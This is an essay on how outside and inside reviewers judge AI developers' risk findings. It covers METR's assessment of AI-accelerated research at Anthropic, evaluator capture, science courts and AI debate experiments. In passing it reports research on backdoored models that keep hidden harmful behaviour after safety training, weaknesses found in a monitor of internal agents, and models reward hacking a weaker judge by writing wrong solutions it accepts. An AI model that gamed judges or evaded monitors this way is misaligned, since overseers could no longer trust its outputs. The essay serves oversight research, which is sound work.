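The main public evidence is an index that merges scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Under different assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later progress look faster by comparison.

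METR then had to work out how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors, such as hiring, had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR called this a guess. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the proportion.

Anthropic's position changed while METR was finishing its work. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on November 5, five days before Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold. METR may have influenced that decision, since Anthropic had the right to redact METR's work before publication and had presumably read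 it. But Anthropic was already moving toward that conclusion, and it did not give METR's findings as its reason.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, went further than her colleagues. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy. She also worked out what a doubling implies for the people doing the research.

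AI models improve through more computing power for training and better algorithms. If each has contributed half of past progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because half of one plus half of three is two. If algorithms have contributed two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling its rate without more computing power for experiments would take nine times the labour. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times for algorithms, which means four to nine times the labour. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because easy discoveries run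 out sooner when research moves faster.

She found it striking that Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The match with her own figure is weaker than it looks, because the polls were emoji votes on the company's messaging system, which METR treated as very loose evidence, and her figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

In July, another METR researcher had taken a different approach. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and every standard economic model he tried then implied that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's output. By Cotra's reasoning, merely doubling researchers' output would have fallen far short of doubling overall progress.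 Others at METR disagreed with Kwa, and he said so at the top of his post. That kind of open disagreement is useful to outsiders, who would otherwise think everyone at METR shared the same view.

### A review from inside the company

Anthropic published its 2025 pilot report with two reviews, one by METR and one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. The researcher Evan Hubinger set up that team in January 2024 to look for ways the company's methods for controlling its models could fail, so its usual job is closer to attacking those methods than to judging them. In one of its first projects, the team trained models with hidden harmful behaviour and showed that standard safety training didn't remove it.

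Staff reviewers don't have to negotiate for access, and they can ask a colleague about an odd result the same afternoon. They may also know about problems that a report leaves out, which METR can find only if somebody mentions them or they show up in the data. But Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, and the reviewers' bosses decide on releases.

Insiders can still be frank, as the CIA's staff were in 1977 when they conceded that Team B was right about mirror-imaging, although this embarrassed the agency. But insiders can also miss problems despite knowing the company well. Nobody at Anthropic noticed for eleven months that the contractors' platforms had no filters against biological weapons. An internal review probably works best as a supplement to an outside one, because the two are likely to miss different things.

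### Producing evidence instead of judging claims

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders should spend less effort judging developers' claims, because what companies say about losing control of AI is usually too vague to verify or disprove. The science is young and has no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. She wants outside groups to form hypotheses about the risk, test them in many ways, and publish as much of the evidence as possible, as scientists do. Her complaint applies to reviewers on every side, since attacking a vague claim mostly shows that it is vague, and agreeing with one tells the public very little.

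An exercise at OpenAI shows what she has in mind. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks probing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and reported finding weaknesses in it. They didn't have to decide whether OpenAI had made a convincing case that its monitoring worked. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

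Cotra expects three benefits if outsiders publish the evidence behind their conclusions. Companies would learn from one another's safety work, which they find hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who don't profit from moving faster, could help debate standards. Everyone could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. Readers would have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but not that it had made every difficult judgement correctly.

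She has an interest here, since METR does this kind of work. In November 2025 METR (2025) had already announced a plan to assess the risk of losing control at each AI company and combine the results into an assessment of the whole industry. Her argument also leaves out the choice of which hypotheses to test. A group that tests only for danger will publish a one-sided set of findings, even if each one is accurate. Someone also has to judge whether the evidence gives a regulator reason to impose restrictions.

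The bigger obstacle is practical. METR gathered this sort of evidence at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR had found most informative. Readers who rely only on the published index can't rule out an acceleration as small as 1.1 times. METR had more reasons for its view, but it could only list what it was withholding and say where a redaction mattered to a conclusion.

### Accuracy or capture?

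In each review in the table, METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk. That could mean Anthropic's ratings were accurate, or that METR has become too close to the company to contradict it.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR can't be a real check because it isn't independent, lacks the staff and has no authority. AP (2026) called it "an independent monitoring group", but METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges notes that an accountant would normally be barred from auditing somebody they had lived with or dated. Gyges was responding to Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but that comparison is weak on one important point because a bank can't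 remove its supervisors.

METR has some answers besides taking no payment. One member of the team behind the November assessment had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict check that person's work. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine. Disclosure lets readers take the ties into account but doesn't remove them, and none of this addresses the complaint about authority. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic halted one planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion.

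The developer also decides what reviewers examine. METR judged the sections on sabotage, misaligned models and automated research, so none of its reviews covered the biological safeguards that Anthropic had overlooked. A reviewer who works through somebody else's argument can also easily accept how it divides up the problem. METR resisted this in May, when it pointed out that research could accelerate long before AI fully automated it. Mowshowitz observed that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, had the power to request an outside review of the August report and hadn't used it. If the trust chose the reviewer and the questions, the company would have less influence over both.

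Anthropic has given up some control over publication. METR wrote its October review of the section on misaligned models from the internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, said that Anthropic made no redactions, and that they changed some wording and improved a method after its comments but kept all their conclusions. Under new terms announced that month, six METR staff would have access like an employee's and could publish without a veto, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

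Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His argument is serious, since speeding up rivals would add to the danger METR was measuring, but it is also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), suggested that Congress should ask to see the full report, so that legislators could check the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

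Agreement alone is weak evidence of whether METR is too close to Anthropic. Suppose that a captured reviewer would agree with a developer 95% of the time, and an honest reviewer 90% of the time because most models so far have been low-risk. Four agreements in a row would be only about 1.2 times as likely from the captured reviewer. Criticism of the developer's argument is stronger evidence. If a captured reviewer would publicly call a weak argument inadequate 10% of the time, and an honest reviewer 50% of the time, METR's verdict in May would be five times as likely from the honest reviewer. These figures are invented, but the reasoning holds as long as captured reviewers are reluctant to embarrass the company.

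The November finding also went against what METR's staff had expected. Mowshowitz was surprised that they hadn't expected it, because he thought the acceleration had been obvious for some time. People who only wanted to confirm their own opinion would not have reported a doubling.

None of this rules out shared assumptions. Team B's members were probably sincere too, and they made the same mistakes as one another. METR and Anthropic recruit from the same circles, so they may overlook the same dangers or worry too much about the same ones. Anthropic could test for this by planting known errors in a draft risk report, some that understate the danger and some that overstate it, and counting how many of each kind METR catches. It used a similar method in 2025, when its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it, and three did.

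## Does it help to have both sides argued?

METR and Anthropic may share assumptions that neither notices. Reviewers told to attack, like the team that examined DeepMind's safety case, list faults without saying how much they matter. Courts deal with both problems by having opponents argue before a neutral judge or jury. Several people have proposed doing the same for disputes about science and technology, and researchers have tested parts of the idea.

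### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, made the best-known proposal in 1967. He thought that scientists who advised the government had too much influence over policy, and that politicians used them to avoid responsibility for decisions. He wanted a public procedure for questions such as whether supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer.

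*Science Court Experiment* summarises the plan for a science court that a Ford administration task force worked out in 1976, the year of Team B. Advocates for each side would present the facts as they saw them and face something like cross-examination. The judges would be scientists not involved in the field. They would publish the facts both sides accepted, their opinions on the rest, and the questions nobody could yet answer. They would not recommend policy.

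Allan Mazur, a sociologist on the task force, had thought of a similar procedure before he heard of Kantrowitz's. Mazur (1993) reports in *The Science Court* that the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed a trial run by January 1977. Days later Jimmy Carter became president, and the White House turned to other matters.

Smaller trials followed. Kantrowitz held hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth on the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal in New York State and on whether missile defence could work. Mazur ran the opening stage of a trial on whether the fields around high-voltage power lines endanger health. The leading scientists on the two sides had testified at the same hearings but had almost no direct contact in three years. Mazur asked the two who warned of a hazard to list their factual claims, then sent the list to their opponents. The opponents complained that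 the claims were vague and untestable. The two rewrote the list, and their opponents thought the new version was much better.

In these trials, the opponents always disagreed about less than anyone had expected. The few claims still in dispute at the end were always ones that no existing data could settle. Mazur therefore decided to leave out the judges, since they could only report that nobody knew. That answer is enough for someone who wants to inform the public, but a company or regulator has to either release an AI model or hold it back, so somebody must rule on whether the remaining doubt is large enough to matter.

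Mazur also noticed that the side losing the policy dispute always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be pushed. Most AI developers still decide for themselves when to release a model, so they have little to gain from a voluntary trial.

Critics doubted that judges could keep facts apart from policy. *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions* (Cranor, 1993) gives the example of toxic chemicals. Opposing scientists might agree on how many laboratory animals developed tumours, but they would probably disagree about what a low dose does to people, because that depends on which assumptions they think prudent. Research scientists also demand strong evidence before they accept a new result, to guard against false alarms, whereas public health officials worry more about missed dangers. Judges who applied the usual scientific standard would therefore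 favour the manufacturer while appearing neutral. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk likes the idea of science courts but rejects Kantrowitz's strict division between facts and policy for a similar reason (*Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, Undark interview, 2022).

Mazur called this objection a red herring. In practice he had never had trouble separating whether the Love Canal chemicals made people ill from what to do about it.

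Both sides have a point, because AI findings involve questions of both fact and policy. Whether Astra can break out of a hardened browser is a factual question that anyone with enough access can check. Whether a model gives "significant help" to a weapon maker depends on how much help counts as significant, and judges who decided that would be making policy. They could avoid this if whoever is responsible for policy set the threshold first and asked them only whether the evidence meets it.

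### Putting a model on trial

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to AI. It borrowed the term "risk case" from Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the Nimrod crash. Haddon-Cave wanted risk cases to replace safety cases, but *Safety Cases* recommends using both. The developer would argue that its system is safe, a group of outside experts would argue that it isn't, and evaluators would read both cases before deciding. The paper describes this as putting AI systems "on trial".

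Clymer and colleagues recommend several rounds of exchange, including some discussion in person. They cite the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration as a partial model. Outside experts sit on these committees, the public can often take part, and the members hold a formal vote. Clymer and colleagues also want regulators to fund the risk cases, so that at least as much expert effort goes into them as into the safety cases.

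The counter-cases against DeepMind's safety case amounted to the prosecution's half of such a trial, but nobody ruled on who was right.

### What an appointed critic does to a group

A 1986 management study by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for a group to recommend a strategy to a company. Some groups talked until they reached a consensus. In others, half the group attacked the other half's recommendation, which the researchers called devil's advocacy. In the rest, half the group built a rival recommendation on opposite assumptions before the two halves debated. This third method, known as dialectical inquiry, is the closest of the three to having both sides argued.

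Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both produced better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at bringing out sound assumptions. But people in the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together, which may be why real committees rarely use either method.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did better than the average of their own members, while consensus groups did not. Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis and found that devil's advocacy, the simpler method, beat a single expert's uncriticised recommendation, but dialectical inquiry did not reliably do so. So a rival team may add little to a good critic.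 These experiments concerned business strategy, though, where other people have to rate the answers because nobody can look up the right one.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that appointed critics do much good. She published two experiments with colleagues in 2001 and describes them in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, participants in groups of four discussed by computer how much to award an injured person. The researchers had secretly written all the messages the participants received. Some participants faced a dissenter who wanted a much higher award. Others got the same arguments from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate.

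People who faced the sincere dissenter thought about both sides of the case, while those who faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the view they already held.

The other experiment, on a management problem, compared three kinds of devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter whom nobody had asked to play a part. One advocate hid her real opinion, one was known to disagree with what she was arguing, and one was known to believe it. Only the sincere dissenter led people to think of more and better solutions. The advocate who believed her argument did no better than the other two. Nemeth's explanation is that people don't try as hard to answer somebody who is playing a role, since they can't change that person's mind.

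Nemeth and her colleagues counted thoughts and solutions, and did not measure whether anyone reached a correct answer. Finding a broken test is useful whether or not the reviewer was assigned to argue that side. But if the results apply to AI risk reviews, developers may dismiss assigned criticism more easily than sincere criticism, which is a reason to recruit reviewers who already hold the view they will argue.

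Team B shows the limit of that advice. Its members believed what they wrote, but they were wrong about bombers, submarines and missiles. A sincere dissenter can make listeners think harder and still be mistaken, so listeners have to be free to reject what the dissenter says.

### One AI advocate or two

Experiments with AI advocates come closer to the problem of reviewing risk findings, because researchers can check whether the judge was right. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed a method called debate, in which AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. Researchers compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and usually has to answer the judge's questions. Half the time, researchers tell the adviser to defend the wrong answer.

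Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges two-choice questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The advocates had the full story and could quote from it, and software marked the quotations that matched the text. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time with no help, 78% with one advocate, and 88% with two arguing for opposite answers. AI judges did worse, but two advocates helped them much more than one did.

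Khan and colleagues then made the advocates more persuasive, mainly by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing. This made the AI judges more accurate when they heard two advocates and less accurate when they heard one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof (2026)* reports that when people played the lone adviser in an earlier experiment, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

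The stories probably made debate look better than it would in many other settings. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves, so part of the benefit came from advocates showing judges passages they could not otherwise see. For AI reviews, this suggests that a second team will help most if it can see the developer's confidential evidence and show the judge some of it.

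People judging AI risk usually have opinions already, and Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges who already had opinions on their topic. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to judge factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy by about seven points, while a single adviser slightly lowered it. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was 15 points among people with mainstream views and about five points among sceptics, though the difference among sceptics could have been due to chance.

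When the single adviser argued against a judge's first answer, the judge abandoned that answer 75% of the time if the adviser was right and 51% if the adviser was wrong. A decision-maker who hears only from a challenge team is in much the same position as these judges, except that the adviser was wrong half the time by design and a real team isn't.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments with 507 people in all. The experiments used stronger AI advocates, and the scientific subjects were unfamiliar ones, chosen so that about half the judges would begin with a mistaken belief. The table shows the judges' accuracy without help and then after hearing the arguments.

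| Experiment | Judges | One advocate | Two opposed advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% to 78% | 60% to 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 48% to 54% | 48% to 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 61.4% to 60.0% | 63.2% to 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 51.3% to 48.8% | 41.3% to 57.6% |

In the last row, the people who heard a debate started much worse than those who heard one adviser, so they had more room to improve. They finished at 57.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the improvement on those questions was not statistically significant.

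AI judges gained little from debate. Carro and colleagues found that it improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop might be due to chance. Most of the other AI judges made no gains comparable to those of the human judges.

Elasky and colleagues studied why debate sometimes fails. They had one AI model solve programming problems or visual puzzles, and a second model, the critic, agree or disagree with each solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five combinations of models, the critic improved the judge's verdicts, mostly by stopping it from approving wrong solutions. The judge's verdicts on correct solutions hardly got worse. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge did much less checking of its own after the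 critic responded because it treated the response as evidence in itself.

Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and it is easier to check a computer program than a claim about catastrophic risk. But the critic in this experiment could agree with the solution, as METR can agree with Anthropic, and one round of criticism gave almost all the benefit. An elaborate trial may not help much more than one competent critic who is free to agree, provided that the judge checks what the critic says.

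### When opponents agree on the test

In a debate, the advocates choose which evidence to bring up. In an adversarial collaboration, a method that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, opponents agree beforehand on a test on which their predictions should differ and on what each result would mean.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt to do this in April and May 2023. Eleven sceptics and eleven experts who were worried about AI discussed how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Over eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median member of the worried group spent 31.

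The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, and many participants did not credit the arguments for their change of mind. Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that events would answer by 2030 and that would change people's estimates. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But even one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7. The sceptics wanted to see demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, whereas the worried group cared more about whether research on controlling AI was succeeding. Evidence that changed one group's estimates might therefore have little effect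 on the other's.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Questioning the same 22 people again would be interesting, now that AI models have broken into real companies' systems.

Adversarial collaboration should work better on narrower questions that people can answer sooner. The laboratory trial with novices, for example, helped bring forecasts of biological risk much closer together. A capability finding is usually narrow enough for this. Astra's Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and two teams could have agreed beforehand what would count, such as breaking into five of ten named systems. Neither team could then have redefined "many" after seeing the result.

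### When should somebody argue for less danger?

A developer that concludes its model is safe has already argued for less danger, with all the evidence and a commercial reason to argue well. A second team on the same side would mostly repeat the developer's case.

A developer that has published a finding of danger may have little reason to argue against it. After OpenAI declared Astra Critical, it gained nothing by making the best case against its own conclusion, and people who warn about AI had no reason to make that case either. The security workers who lost access to some of Astra's functions did have a reason, but they had not seen the tests.

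If a regulator or outside evaluator finds that an AI system is dangerous, nobody needs to appoint an opponent to challenge the finding, because the developer will object and can afford to do it well. Appointing one makes most sense when the developer itself makes the finding and the resulting restriction is expensive. If the restriction is only a cheap filter, challenging it would cost more than it could save.

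Arguing for less danger is also riskier than arguing for more. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers make 1,000 findings of danger, of which 900 are right and 100 are false alarms, and that a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, a team that gets 50 of them overturned prevents 50 units. If it also gets one correct finding overturned, it causes 99 units and does more harm than good.

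Suppose that 990 of 1,000 findings of safety are right and ten are wrong. If a team arguing for more danger gets half of the wrong ones overturned, it prevents five missed dangers, or 495 units of harm. It could also get nearly 495 safe models restricted and still reduce total harm.

If a missed danger were only nine times as bad, the team arguing for less danger could still tolerate only five mistakes among the 900 correct findings. A careful judge would prevent some of these mistakes, and the team could also make its mistakes less harmful by asking for less. For instance, it could propose restoring a restricted function to vetted security workers instead of to everybody.

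### Keeping that team honest

Whoever commissions a team to argue for less danger can keep the restriction in force until the judge rules, so that merely raising doubt doesn't help that side the way it helped the cigarette companies. A deadline for the ruling would keep customers from waiting indefinitely.

The developer should not choose or pay the team, and its members should earn the same whether they win or lose. Readers need to know the team's instructions so they don't mistake an assigned argument for a neutral opinion. The team should also have to reveal any evidence it finds against its own side, as prosecutors in England and the United States must disclose evidence that helps the defence.

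Each team member could write down their own estimate of the danger before starting and again at the end, and the judge could publish these estimates with the ruling. If a team argued that a model was harmless while its members put the chance of danger at 60%, readers would know that the members didn't believe their own argument. The estimates would also show whether the team had any sincere dissenters, whom Nemeth's experiments suggest people take more seriously.

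Finally, the team must be free to give up and say publicly that it looked hard and found no good reason to doubt the finding, which it can't do if it always has to produce an argument.

### Three objections

Giving both sides a hearing can make a lopsided question look evenly balanced, as newspapers did with passive smoking. The experiments offer some reassurance. Rahman and colleagues used COVID-19 claims that experts had already checked, and judges became more accurate even though every debate gave the wrong side equal time. But the judges always had exactly two answers to choose from, one of them right, so the results don't show how judges cope with a dispute in which one side has almost nothing to say.

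The judge can reduce the problem by publishing a probability, or at least a rough category, instead of a summary that gives each team a paragraph. Mazur's lists of agreed and disputed facts would also help, since a reader who sees 40 agreed facts and two disputed ones won't think everything is in doubt.

Unequal teams are harder to handle. Team B's eminent members faced junior analysts, and an AI company can spend far more than any group of outside reviewers. The debate experiments mostly avoided this problem. The accuracy figures from Khan and colleagues, for example, come from debates between two copies of the same model. Public money for the weaker side, as Clymer and colleagues suggest, would narrow the gap in skill, but outsiders would still lack the developer's knowledge of its own model. They would also need access to the same evidence and time to work through it.

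Khan and colleagues had their advocates swap sides when comparing how persuasive they were, because some answers are easier to defend than others. Reviewers could similarly swap sides on a few written questions. If the judge picked the same team before and after the swap, the judge would be responding to the team's skill.

Rhetoric may also mislead judges, and the clearest evidence is an experiment in which AI models learned to exploit this weakness. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. A model trained this way learns to write wrong solutions that the judge accepts. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%.

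In early runs, however, the critic had no word limit. Its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every time, even against correct solutions. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but kept the critic from explaining subtle points. Reviewers of a risk report need more than 150 words, but some limit would stop either team from overwhelming the judge with long arguments.

People who run such exchanges can borrow other protections from the experiments. They can have someone check every quotation, as the software did in the story experiment, and ask the judge to record which claims they verified and how. They can also use several judges. In the study by Carro and colleagues, groups of people who cast weighted votes went from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any group method.

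Discussion among the judges may be less helpful. When Carro and colleagues had similar AI judges deliberate together, a minority that started with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. More varied panels showed the opposite pattern. Human judges might behave differently, but writing down their verdicts before they confer would be an easy precaution.
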